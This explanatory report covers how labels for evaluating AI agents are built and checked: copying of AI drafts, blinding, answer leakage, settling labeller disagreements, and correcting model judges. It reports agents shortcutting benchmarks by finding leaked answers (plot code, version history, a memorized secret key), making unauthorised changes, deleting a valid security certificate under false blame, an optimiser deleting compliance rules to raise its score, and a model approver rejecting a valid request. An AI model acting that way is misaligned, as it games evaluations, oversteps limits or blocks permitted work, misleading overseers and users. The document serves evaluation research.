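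The refund shop's experts may copy less than the crowdworkers did, because the themes were a matter of interpretation and the crowdworkers had no special knowledge of the community. Some suggestions may also have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked, which would make the assisted labels better. The experiment can't separate this help from copying, because it compared the assisted labels only with the unaided majority. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a person's approval makes a label independent. Doctronic's physicians, for example, were reviewing renewals that the AI had already recommended, so their 91% agreement may include some copying.

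### Datadog's labels

Datadog, a company that sells tools for monitoring software, uses its own agent to help build the labels for testing that agent. Bits Investigation looks into outages and slowdowns in customers' systems and names a root cause, such as a program that ran out of memory. At first, people supplied the answers. Shan and Ratchford, in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, describe a benchmark of real incidents at Datadog that the human responders had labelled. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.)

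Barton explains in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (April 2026) that Datadog's labeling used up engineers' hours faster than it produced labels, and that the labels still did not represent the range of real incidents. The company therefore turned to customers' feedback on the agent's investigations, which let it create labels about ten times as fast.

A customer may write only "it was slow". The agent combines this comment with the records of the investigation, works out which service was slow, and drafts a chain of causes from the first alert to the root cause. Reviewers then check and refine the draft instead of assembling it themselves. Validation time per label fell by more than 95% in one week. Datadog has since reduced human involvement further. Each label now receives confidence scores for qualities such as thoroughness, specificity and accuracy,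 and labels that score below a threshold go to a person.

There is a reasonable case for this method. The agent has more information when it drafts the label than it had during the investigation, because the customer may have told it that its first answer was wrong. Datadog also ran several alignment studies comparing the agent's root causes with human judgment, and Barton reports a roughly 30% increase in the quality of the root causes in the labels. Thousands of good labels could also be more useful than a few hundred perfect ones if the smaller set omitted whole types of failure.

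However, Barton gives no results from the alignment studies and does not say whether the judges wrote down their own answers before they saw the agent's. If they read the agent's detailed causal chain first, they may have accepted it as readily as the crowdworkers accepted GPT-4's themes. The confidence threshold helps only if wrong labels get low scores, but a mistaken explanation can be thorough and specific. The customer may also have confirmed a plausible cause without investigating further, in which case the feedback Datadog received already repeated the agent's answer.

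Shan and Ratchford describe an incident in which an early version of the agent found that a program had crashed because it ran out of memory. A later version traced the memory shortage to a flood of unusually large messages. If a customer had accepted the first answer and the agent had built a label from it, the later version might have scored no better, or even worse, for finding the deeper cause. Datadog could measure this risk by asking engineers to investigate a random sample of incidents without the agent's report and comparing their answers with the labels.

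### Blind relabelling in MasDrift

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASDRIFT*, carried out such a check on a smaller scale. They tested whether teams of agents respect limits set by the user, such as an instruction to prepare a batch of payments but not send it. A model drafted three yes-or-no verdicts on each run: whether an agent did something unauthorised, whether an agent disclosed sensitive information to the wrong audience, and whether the user's restriction got lost as agents passed the task along. A person then read the raw trace and confirmed or reversed each verdict.

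To check these labels, two of the researchers, neither of whom had produced them, relabelled 141 runs without seeing the labels or each other's answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 1.00 on unauthorised actions, 0.95 on disclosure and 0.85 on lost restrictions, a question that applied to only 132 of the runs. Both matched every original label on unauthorised actions, though by the rule of three, up to about 2% of those labels could still differ from a blind reader's.

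Blind relabelling measures how much the labels differ from independent ones. It does not reveal how often the first reader copied the draft, but measuring that difference is more useful to anyone who wants to rely on the labels, because copying a correct draft does no harm.

The check has two weaknesses. Both relabellers belonged to the research team and may have shared its assumptions about borderline cases. The team also reviewed the relabellers' disagreements with the original labels itself, and upheld the original label every time. The original labels may have been right, since most disputes over lost restrictions concerned a strict rule about dropped wording that had led to no violation. But the reviewers may also have known which label was the original and deferred to it. An outside reviewer who saw the two labels in random order would have provided stronger evidence.

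### When everyone reads the same records

Hiding the agent's answer does not help if the labeller relies on the same faulty evidence as the agent. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, experts had made the labels by reading the same image as the AI. The review found no study in which the AI's output had entered the labels, so this was not incorporation bias in the strict sense. But if an X-ray doesn't show a lesion, the expert and the AI will both miss it and agree that the tooth is healthy.

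One commercial system detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference was two people's readings of the same X-rays. The same family of systems detected 47.9% in another study, where the reference came from specialists who examined three-dimensional scans without seeing the X-rays. The studies involved different patients, and the first included only 60 teeth, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap.

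The shop had this problem with the son's refund. An expert with the same outdated account record would have approved the refund even without knowing what the agent did. Only a source that the agent lacked, such as the log of the mother's phone call, could reveal the error. Similarly, a judge that is the same model as the agent may misread an ambiguous clause of the returns policy in the same way.

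### When the answer reaches the agent

Developers often replay labelled cases to test a new version of an agent. Suppose the shop replays an old refund request using today's order record, which includes the note "refund reversed by staff". The new version reads the note, refuses the refund and passes. It might have repeated the old mistake if it had seen the record as it was when the request was made.

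At Datadog, the agent could benefit from the answer without seeing it. Each test case includes a snapshot of what the agent could have looked up at the time. Early snapshots covered only the signals related to the root cause, which Barton compares to "an open-book exam with only the relevant pages". Whoever selected those signals already knew the cause, so the agent had few false leads to follow.

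Datadog discarded many of these labels and rebuilt them with background errors and unrelated services included. The pass rate fell by about 11%, and the number of labels fell by 35%. Some of the drop in the pass rate may have come from the change in which cases remained. Datadog couldn't add the missing signals to the old snapshots because it keeps the underlying measurements for only a limited time.

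Barton says that the evaluations now predict how the agent performs in production, but gives no figures. The new snapshots may still contain a hint, because Datadog chooses the extra material by starting from the known chain of causes and adding components that, for instance, belong to the same team or have similar names. The true cause may therefore still be near the centre of what the agent sees. It would be safer to choose the material from the initial alert alone, before anyone knows the cause.

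The test environment can also contain the answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from two benchmarks widely used in industry. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting code without running the programs. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the human-written fix in the project's version history. Removing files can't prevent every leak. In a security test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it had apparently memorized from its training data, and the graders weren't sure whether to count this as a violation.

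Mohl and colleagues used models to scan the transcripts for such flaws. When they checked these scanners on the test set, the human graders could see a scanner's output before giving their own verdict. GPT-5.4's measured sensitivity to exposed answers, 70%, may therefore be too high.

An agent with web access can find answers online even if nobody left them in its environment. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web while answering medical exam questions, many of which are online with their answers. Their main test subject, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, came across the answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams. It had a correct tentative answer 19% of the time just before it found the published answer and 79% of the time just after. The 19% understates what the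 agent knew, because a step without a tentative answer counted as wrong.

The effect on an agent's overall score can be much smaller. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it evidently didn't need those pages to answer most of the questions.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. This matches the difference between Tongyi's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no detected leakage (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which can account for at most two percentage points. The other questions with signs of leakage may simply have been easier.

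The refund agent can probably search the shop's old tickets, even though it may have no reason to search the web. If experts record their labels in those tickets, or staff discuss a mistaken refund in the comments, a replayed agent can find the answer in the same way.

### A blinding protocol for the refund shop

The shop can prevent most of this leakage with some preparation.

1. Freeze the evidence. When the agent makes a decision, a program saves the order, account, payment history and policy as they stand at that moment. It copies them directly from the shop's systems and includes records that the agent never opened. Later evidence, such as the log of the mother's call, goes into a second file with its date.
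2. Hide the verdict. The labeller sees the customer's messages up to the point where the agent reveals its decision. The shop removes the agent's notes, any ticket status it set, the resulting payment and any warning from a checker.
3. Label before the reveal. Using the first file, the labeller lists the decisions that a careful employee could have made. They then open the second file and write down what the policy actually required, including the amount. The system locks both answers before it shows the rest of the trace, which the labeller needs in order to look for skipped checks and failed payments.
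4. Record changes separately. A labeller who changes an answer after the reveal has to name the fact they had missed.
5. Plant false verdicts. If labellers see the agent's verdict at any stage before they commit to an answer, the shop occasionally shows them a wrong one to measure how often they accept it.
6. Relabel a blind subsample. If the agent or another model helped with some labels, a second expert labels a random selection of those cases without seeing the draft or the first expert's answer.
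7. Keep labels away from the agent. The shop stores them where the agent can't read them and replays cases only from the frozen files. It blocks web searches or, as Wang and colleagues recommend, keeps a record of them for auditors. It also withholds some labelled cases from the developer.

One drawback of hiding the verdict is that the agent may have noticed something the expert overlooked. An expert who forgot about the holiday extension would mark the €80 headphone refund as an error, when reading the agent's reasoning would have reminded them. The fourth step still lets the expert correct the label by citing the extension. If experts often switch to the agent's answer without citing a new fact, they are probably copying it.

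Hiding the verdict will sometimes fail. An agent may write "good news!" several messages before it pays, and cutting the conversation there could remove a fact that the customer mentioned later. For these cases the shop needs to know the copying rate. Labellers who see a false verdict accept it either because they copy it or because they would have made the same mistake unaided. If a is the share of false verdicts they accept, and m is the share of the same cases that blind labellers get wrong in the same way, then

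a = c + (1 − c) × m, so c = (a − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose the shop plants 100 false verdicts in cases with known answers. Labellers who see the verdicts accept 46 of them, while blind labellers make the same mistake in 10. The copying rate is then 0.36/0.90, or 0.4, so the shop can correct a measured error rate of 6% by dividing it by 0.6, which gives 10%. With only 100 planted verdicts, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 8.5% to 12%, even if the shop treats the blind labellers' 10 mistakes as exact.

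The planted verdicts should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because experts who reject absurd verdicts may still accept plausible ones. The planted verdicts must also stay in the labelling system, where they can't trigger a payment. The shop should tell its experts that some verdicts may be false, which is fairer to them and may make them more careful. But the measured copying rate then applies only while the shop keeps giving that warning.

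Blind relabelling requires no invented mistakes, but it works poorly when errors are rare. If the agent is wrong in 10% of cases, a blind relabelling of 200 cases will include about 20 agent errors, and with c = 0.4 the assisted labels will have missed about 8 of them. At the refund shop's error rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 200 would usually contain no errors, and even 200 decisions from the high-risk stratum would contain only about six. A shop with so few errors can use planted verdicts to learn more about how often labellers copy the agent.

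## Settling cases on which labellers disagree

Suppose the refund shop has two experts label each sampled decision without seeing each other's answers. Each catches 80% of the real errors and wrongly marks 1% of the correct decisions as errors, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a sample of 1,000 decisions, they will disagree on about 20, although the agent made only about 2 errors. The shop will report an error rate of 2.2% if it counts every disputed decision as an error, and 0.14% if it counts none of them.

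### Why labellers disagree

Some disputes come from slips, such as misreading a delivery date or clicking the wrong button, and a fresh reader will usually get these cases right. If a third expert of the same quality labels the 20 disputed decisions and the shop takes the label that two of the three chose, the measured rate is about 0.21%, close to the true 0.2%. The match is partly luck, because the remaining false alarms roughly cancel the missed errors. Still, a single expert would have reported 1.16%, and the third expert adds only 20 labels.

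A third expert helps much less when evidence is missing. If only one of the three remembers the holiday extension, the other two will outvote the one who is right. The shop should find the notice that announced the extension, add it to the evidence packet and ask the original two experts to label the decision again. It should also recheck other refunds from the same weeks, including those the experts agreed on.

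An unclear rule causes recurring disputes. If a shop's policy allows returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the period starts at dispatch or delivery, each new panel may settle the question differently. Whoever is responsible for the returns policy has to choose one reading, and the shop must then add it to the labelling rule and relabel the affected cases.

Labellers may also understand a rule and still think it is wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to the internal ticket about the fault. The benchmark counts the comment as unauthorised because the user asked only for a reply, but some managers would be pleased if an assistant added it.

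More discussion is unlikely to settle such a dispute. Somebody accountable for the agent has to pick a rule, and readers should be able to see how much the choice matters. In this benchmark, 15.2% of runs contained an unauthorised change under the standard rule, but only 7.6% did when the researchers counted just the changes outsiders could see. The models' ranking changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two rules. The choice of rule therefore matters less for choosing between models than for estimating how often an agent oversteps.

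To tell these causes apart, the shop can ask both experts to write down the fact and the policy clause behind each label. Experts who cite different facts probably have an evidence problem, while those who cite the same facts but read the clause differently have a rule problem. An expert who can't reconstruct a reason for a label probably made a slip.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who mark nearly everything "correct" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

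κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two labellers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks to test whether agents damage their own correct work when someone falsely blames it for a fault. In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed, deleted the certificate anyway and broke the site's encrypted connection. Before releasing the tasks, two human reviewers independently judged whether each was fit for use. They agreed on 340 of 365, or 93.2%, but kappa was only 0.64. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

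pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.932 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.81

so the reviewers would have agreed on about 81% of the tasks by chance.

If each reviewer either approved or rejected every task, and both approved equally often, each must have approved about 89% of them. Both would then have rejected about 26 tasks, and only one would have rejected another 25. So of the tasks that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only about half. These reviewers were judging test tasks, not agents' decisions, but reviewers of an agent's decisions can also agree often overall and just as weakly on which ones are errors.

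Kappa is unstable when errors are very rare. Suppose each of the shop's experts marks 2 errors in a random sample of 1,000 decisions. If they both marked one of the same errors, they agree on 99.8% of decisions and kappa is 0.50, but if they marked none of the same errors, they agree on 99.6% and kappa is about zero. Because one shared error can change kappa this much, the shop should also publish how many errors each expert marked and how many they both marked. Even a kappa of 1 would not prove the labels right, because both experts could have forgotten the holiday extension and made the same mistakes.

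### What each way of settling disputes hides

The two labellers can discuss the case until they agree. Discussion is a good way to bring out a fact that one of them overlooked, but readers can't tell from the final label whether a new fact or the more senior colleague settled the matter. In the study by Mao and colleagues, disputed tasks were revised and jointly rechecked before release. Agreement on the released tasks was therefore complete by design, and readers can judge how hard the decisions were only because the researchers also published the first-round figure.

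In Mao and colleagues' protocol, two experts independently label 60 of the agents' runs and quote the message or action behind each label. A third expert reads both explanations and settles disagreements, and the original labels stay on file. The explanations make it easier to spot a missed fact, though the third expert may also favour whoever argues better. The main weakness is that the third expert never sees cases on which the first two made the same mistake. The shop could also send the third expert a few undisputed cases, without saying which they are.

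A panel votes on every case instead of only the disputed ones. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information*, a 2024 test of chatbots, a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. A majority can mean that everyone agreed or that one vote decided the result, and a reader who sees only the final labels can't tell which. If an odd number of people must each choose between "correct" and "error", there will always be a majority, however evenly they are divided.

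The shop could also let one expert settle every dispute. The rulings will probably be consistent, which is useful when the rule is unclear, but the error rate may then depend heavily on that person's views. To check how much it does, the shop could have a second expert rule on some of the same disputes without seeing the first expert's rulings.

Statistical pooling gives more weight to labellers who seem more reliable. The best-known method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. The method starts by treating the majority label on each case as the truth and uses it to estimate every labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate. It then uses these rates to calculate the probability that each decision is an error, and uses those probabilities to estimate the rates again. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

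Suppose the method finds that expert A catches 90% of errors and wrongly marks 1% of correct decisions, while B and C each catch 60% and wrongly mark 10%. In the high-risk stratum, 3% of decisions are wrong. If A alone marks a decision as an error, the odds that it really is one are

(0.03/0.97) × (0.9/0.01) × (0.4/0.9)² = 0.55

which is a probability of about 35%. If B and C mark a decision and A does not, the probability is only about 10%. A majority vote would call the second decision an error and the first one correct, even though the first is more likely to be wrong.

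The calculation assumes that the labellers make their mistakes independently. If B and C read only the transcript and A also opens the order record, B and C will often agree, and the method may rate A as the unreliable one. Estimating each labeller's sensitivity also requires enough errors by the agent, and a random sample of 1,000 refund decisions contains only about two, which is far too few.

### When the recorded failure was not the agent's

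A person and an automatic grader can also disagree. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents operated websites and desktop software. The labellers decided whether the agent had really failed before looking for the cause.

| Verdict on the recorded failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
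| The agent failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent succeeded, but the grader rejected its work | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| The evidence was insufficient | 5 | 3.3% |

At least 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3%, were therefore not the agent's fault. If the five unclear runs also belonged in that group, the share would be 18.7%. In one run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations and the grader still failed it. In another, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The review covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the same graders passed work that was wrong.

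Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs without seeing each other's answers. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs: all 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups gave a run the same label, that label was final. If they differed, a majority vote decided. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on. Anyone copying this design would need a rule for ties, since four labels can split two against two.

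The models mostly disagreed about why an agent had failed, and disagreed on the verdict in only about 11 of the 150 runs. The refund shop could avoid a lot of argument by settling whether a decision was wrong before asking why. It needs only the first answer to calculate its error rate.

The number of failures blamed on something other than the agent depended heavily on who did the labelling. Among the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet found 8 that were not the agent's fault, GPT-5.5 found 14, and the two human groups found 14 and 21, although all of them had the same written guide and recordings. These runs were harder than average because they included every dispute between the models, but any one of these labellers working alone could have published a figure that another would have rejected. Dong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% around their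 15.3%, which accounts for chance in which runs were sampled but not for the choice of labeller.

Removing the screenshots made the agents look worse. A labeller who can't see the finished work has little reason to doubt a recorded failure. GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts, and the number of grader mistakes it detected fell from 14 to 8. Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts, and the number it detected fell from 10 to 6.

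### Reporting cases that stay contested

Competent labellers still disagree on some cases after seeing all the evidence. A check of the labels in *Task Success Is Not Enough* shows how much the treatment of these cases can matter. Three volunteers who had not worked on the benchmark judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 possible changes, such as an email reply or a comment on a ticket. They did not see the benchmark's own labels and could answer "unsure".

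At least two of the three agreed on "yes" or "no" for 78 changes, and this majority matched the benchmark's label for 72 of them. The other 28 changes had no such majority.

| Treatment of the 28 contested changes | Matches | Out of | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72 | 78 | 92% |
| Count them as mismatches | 72 | 106 | 68% |
| Count them as matches | 100 | 106 | 94% |

The paper reports the 92% and states that 28 changes had no majority. Its confidence interval for the 92%, from 84% to 96%, covers only the 78 clearer cases. If someone settled the other 28, the figure could fall anywhere from 68% to 94%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end of that range, but the votes don't show where in between it lies.

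The 28 contested cases are visible only because the volunteers could answer "unsure", which they did in 75 of their 318 judgments. If they could only have answered "yes" or "no", every change would have had a majority answer, and the benchmark's agreement with people would have looked like a single, firm number.

Reporting the direction of the mismatches also helps. In all six, the majority of volunteers allowed a change that the benchmark forbade. By the volunteers' standard, the benchmark is somewhat too strict, so its violation rates are probably too high.

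When a shop samples some decisions more heavily than others, it needs to weight contested cases the same way as any other label. Suppose the refund shop labels 500 high-risk decisions and 500 others. It finds 15 errors and 10 contested cases in the first group, and no errors and 1 contested case in the second. The weighted error rate is 0.15% if none of the contested cases is an error and 0.44% if all of them are. The ten high-risk cases account for 0.10 percentage points of this range, and the single low-risk case accounts for 0.19. If the shop can pay for one more expert opinion, getting it on the low-risk case would narrow the range most.

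### Why the developer should appeal but not vote

The developer doesn't need a vote to give the other labellers facts that would settle a dispute. It often has such facts, which is the best argument for giving it a seat on the panel, but its vote would matter most when the facts had failed to persuade the others. If two independent experts split on ten decisions, a developer with the deciding vote could clear its agent in all ten, and its fiercest critic, given the same vote, could count all ten as errors. Even an honest developer will tend to read an ambiguous clause the way it did when it built the agent.

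Appeals can also distort the error rate, even when every appeal is justified. Suppose the experts mark 30 decisions as errors. Six of these were correct, but the experts also missed six real errors, so the total happens to be right. The developer appeals against the six wrongly marked decisions and wins each time, but nobody appeals against the six missed errors. The count drops to 24, which is 20% too low. To balance this, the shop should have the same right to challenge labels of "correct", though somebody else may have to appeal on behalf of customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

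An appeal should also rest on a fact that the labeller can check. Mao and colleagues tried a similar rule on agents, telling them to demand fresh, checkable evidence before undoing work they had already verified. Across two models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work fell from 42% to 13%. People may give in to unsupported objections less often than these models did, but the result matters for anyone who uses a model as a labeller.

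A developer may also object to the conditions of a whole test rather than to a single label. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a test of chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test graded answers to voters, not actions by agents. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. The share was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

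A developer with a poor result could object that the test did not reproduce what voters see. Fortune (2024) described an earlier election test that sent questions to models through developer interfaces, which are built for programs, and noted that this does not exactly represent how people use chatbots. The difference could matter for Claude because, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), its election safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information. A test without those safeguards might grade a product that few voters use.

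Such an objection would not make a wrong registration deadline right. It would challenge only whether the measured error rate applies to ordinary users.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards had "pointed people to reliable sources". This is compatible with the nonprofit's result because the two organisations were grading different things. An answer can link to the official election website and still give the wrong date.

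Evaluators can also use similar terms but apply different rules. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026), another outside test, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD considered the inaccurate and outdated answers, which made up 12%, potentially misleading. Gardner puts the share that could mislead a voter at 5.9%, but counts an answer only if it might cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The two figures therefore can't show which set of chatbots was better.

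A tester can prepare for an objection about the interface by putting the same questions to the developer interface and the public website on the same day. Labellers would grade the answers without knowing which of the two produced them, and the tester would publish the two error rates side by side. The developer would list the safeguards active in each, because an outsider can't see them. Ideally it would publish this list before the test, when neither side knows which conditions will produce the lower error rate.

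## Using a model as labeller, and grading without labels

The refund shop's experts can label about 1,000 decisions a month. A model judge, meaning a language model used as a labeller, could label all 100,000. In tests by Im, verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three cents each, so labelling a month's decisions would cost the shop roughly $3,000. But the shop would still need human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong.

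### A consistent judge that passed most failures

In a study by Im, agents handled 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, based on 90 tasks with stored answers. In one conversation, an agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The agent failed when checked against the stored answer, but the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and passed it. The same model also powered half of the agents.

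When this judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the stored answers on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations labelled as failures in the stored answers. Grading a conversation again is therefore a poor test of whether a judge is right.

Im then compared the judge with the two annotators, who had labelled 120 of these conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a forbidden change to the data. GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on whether it saw the policy and the full transcript.

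The table compares several evaluators with the human labels. The judges saw full transcripts. The percentages are calculated from Im's estimates for all 2,160 conversations and concern whether the agent handled the task correctly.

| Evaluator | Failures it caught | Correct conversations it failed | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 9% | 9 |
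| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 100% | 74% | 0 |
| Trace check | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| Stored answer | 84% | 20% | 0 |

The stronger model caught far more failures, but giving it the policy made it so strict that it marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations the annotators considered correct in every respect. In the refund shop, a false positive rate of 74% would produce about 74,000 false alarms a month, and even 23% would produce 23,000. Newer models may do better, but a shop can't tell from a model's general ability how well it will grade refunds.

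### What the trace check needs to know

The trace check uses no model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the way Im defined them guaranteed that result. Im counted a conversation among the 11 if the annotators considered the agent's decision wrong and the agent had made a change the task did not call for, and the check flags every such change.

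The check caught 24 of the 53 wrong decisions about changing data that the annotators found. In most of the others, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, an agent that refunded €800 instead of €80 would pass the check.

The check also took the first fact from the benchmark's stored answers, which a live service doesn't have. Im suggests specifying for each type of request whether the agent should change anything. This would work for a customer who only asks when a parcel will arrive, because that question should never lead to a payment. It would not work for refund requests, because some should be granted and others refused. The shop would have to decide whether each customer was owed the money, which is the label it was trying to avoid paying for. The check is still worth running on the simpler requests, where it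 costs almost nothing.

Im also tried using a model to approve changes before the agent made them. Without this safeguard, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding it produced no statistically significant reduction. In one case, the model rejected a valid request five times because the software had cut each message to 800 characters, which removed the order's pending status, starting at character 950. A shop that shortens its evidence packets to save money could get the same kind of mistake in its labels.

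### Problems that the judge noticed but nobody counted

A judge's findings can also get lost after it has made them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined a Singapore coffee brand's ordering agent using generated conversations instead of customer traffic. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic evaluation caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic evaluation marked none of the conversations as failed.

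The model flagged more problems than these results suggest. In another set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. But the scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the model filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail check did not use the form. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

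Some of the notes may have been false alarms, but a person could have checked them. The refund shop should give its judge the same questions as its human labellers. It should also plant a few known errors in the judge's input each month and see whether they appear in the final count.

### Model labels inside the reference standard

A firm that runs out of human labels may use a model to produce the rest of the reference standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes doing this for a test of code quality, part of a study mostly about contract and compliance review. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories. Wahi's team then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a five-point scale, and used it to score the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that the paper argues against this arrangement, and says the alternative was no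 benchmark.

A judge tuned on 15 directories matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies 41% (16 of 39) on the directories it wasn't tuned on. The instructions probably fitted the first 15 too closely. But when the judge disagrees with another model's label, either could be wrong. Wahi could tell these two explanations apart by having engineers score a random sample of the 39.

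People did write the contract and compliance labels, but the program that loaded them into the test changed some of them. Reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules and explained why. The program looked for a particular piece of text in each record and, if it was missing, stored "no violation" even where the reviewer's comment described one. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was therefore labelled compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission and was marked wrong, and an automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to improve its score. The refund shop could catch such a fault by comparing a few stored labels with the experts' written reasons.

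### Correcting the judge's count

If the shop knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the error rate without correcting any individual label. With m for the share of decisions that the judge marks, p for the agent's true error rate, s for the judge's sensitivity and f for its false positive rate, the earlier formula for the measured rate becomes

m = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

Solving for p gives

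p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the refund judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the judge marks 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998, or about 1.18%, of decisions as errors. The correction gives (0.01178 − 0.01) / 0.89, which equals the true rate of 0.2%.

In practice the shop has to estimate the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f from decisions that people have labelled. If it wrongly puts the sensitivity at 80%, the corrected rate is 0.23%, which is close enough. If it puts the false positive rate at 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is 0.42%, more than double the truth. At 1.2%, the corrected rate is negative. Errors in the false positive rate matter far more than errors in the sensitivity because so few decisions are wrong. Dobi and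 colleagues make the same point about rare violations at Pinterest, and estimate both rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample.

An error of 0.2 points is easy to make, because the standard error is about 0.3 points when experts label 1,000 correct decisions to estimate a false positive rate of 1%. The shop would need roughly 6,300 such labels for the corrected rate to be as precise as a plain count of errors in 1,000 random decisions. The correction also fails if the judge never marks anything, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, because s and f are then both zero in the data and the formula divides zero by zero.

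A shop that only wants to know whether its agent meets a limit can convert the limit instead of the error rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. If the limit is 0.3% true errors, the converted limit is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.003, or 1.27% of decisions marked as errors by the judge. The judge marked 1.18% of the agent's decisions, so the agent passes. But if the false positive rate were underestimated at 0.8%, the converted limit would be 1.07% and the same agent would fail.

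### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the judge's two error rates and measures only how far its count is off. The shop runs the judge on everything, draws a random sample for its experts and compares the two sets of labels:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all decisions + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge marks 1.18% of all decisions as errors. In a random sample of 1,000 decisions, it marks 12 as errors, while experts find 2. The judge's rate is 1 percentage point too high on the sample, so the estimated error rate for all decisions is 1.18% − 1%, or 0.18%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method under that name. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it less precise. In one deforestation example, the method needed 40 human labels with a poor model to reach a conclusion that needed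 35 without any model.

A later version, PPI++, reduces the judge's influence when the judge is weak:

estimated rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all decisions − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best λ for the refund judge is about 0.15. The estimate is then 0.2% + 0.15 × (1.18% − 1.2%), which is still about 0.2%.

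*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies the formulas to the refund shop, with human labels on 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and the judge's verdicts on the rest.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.14 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.36 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.32 |
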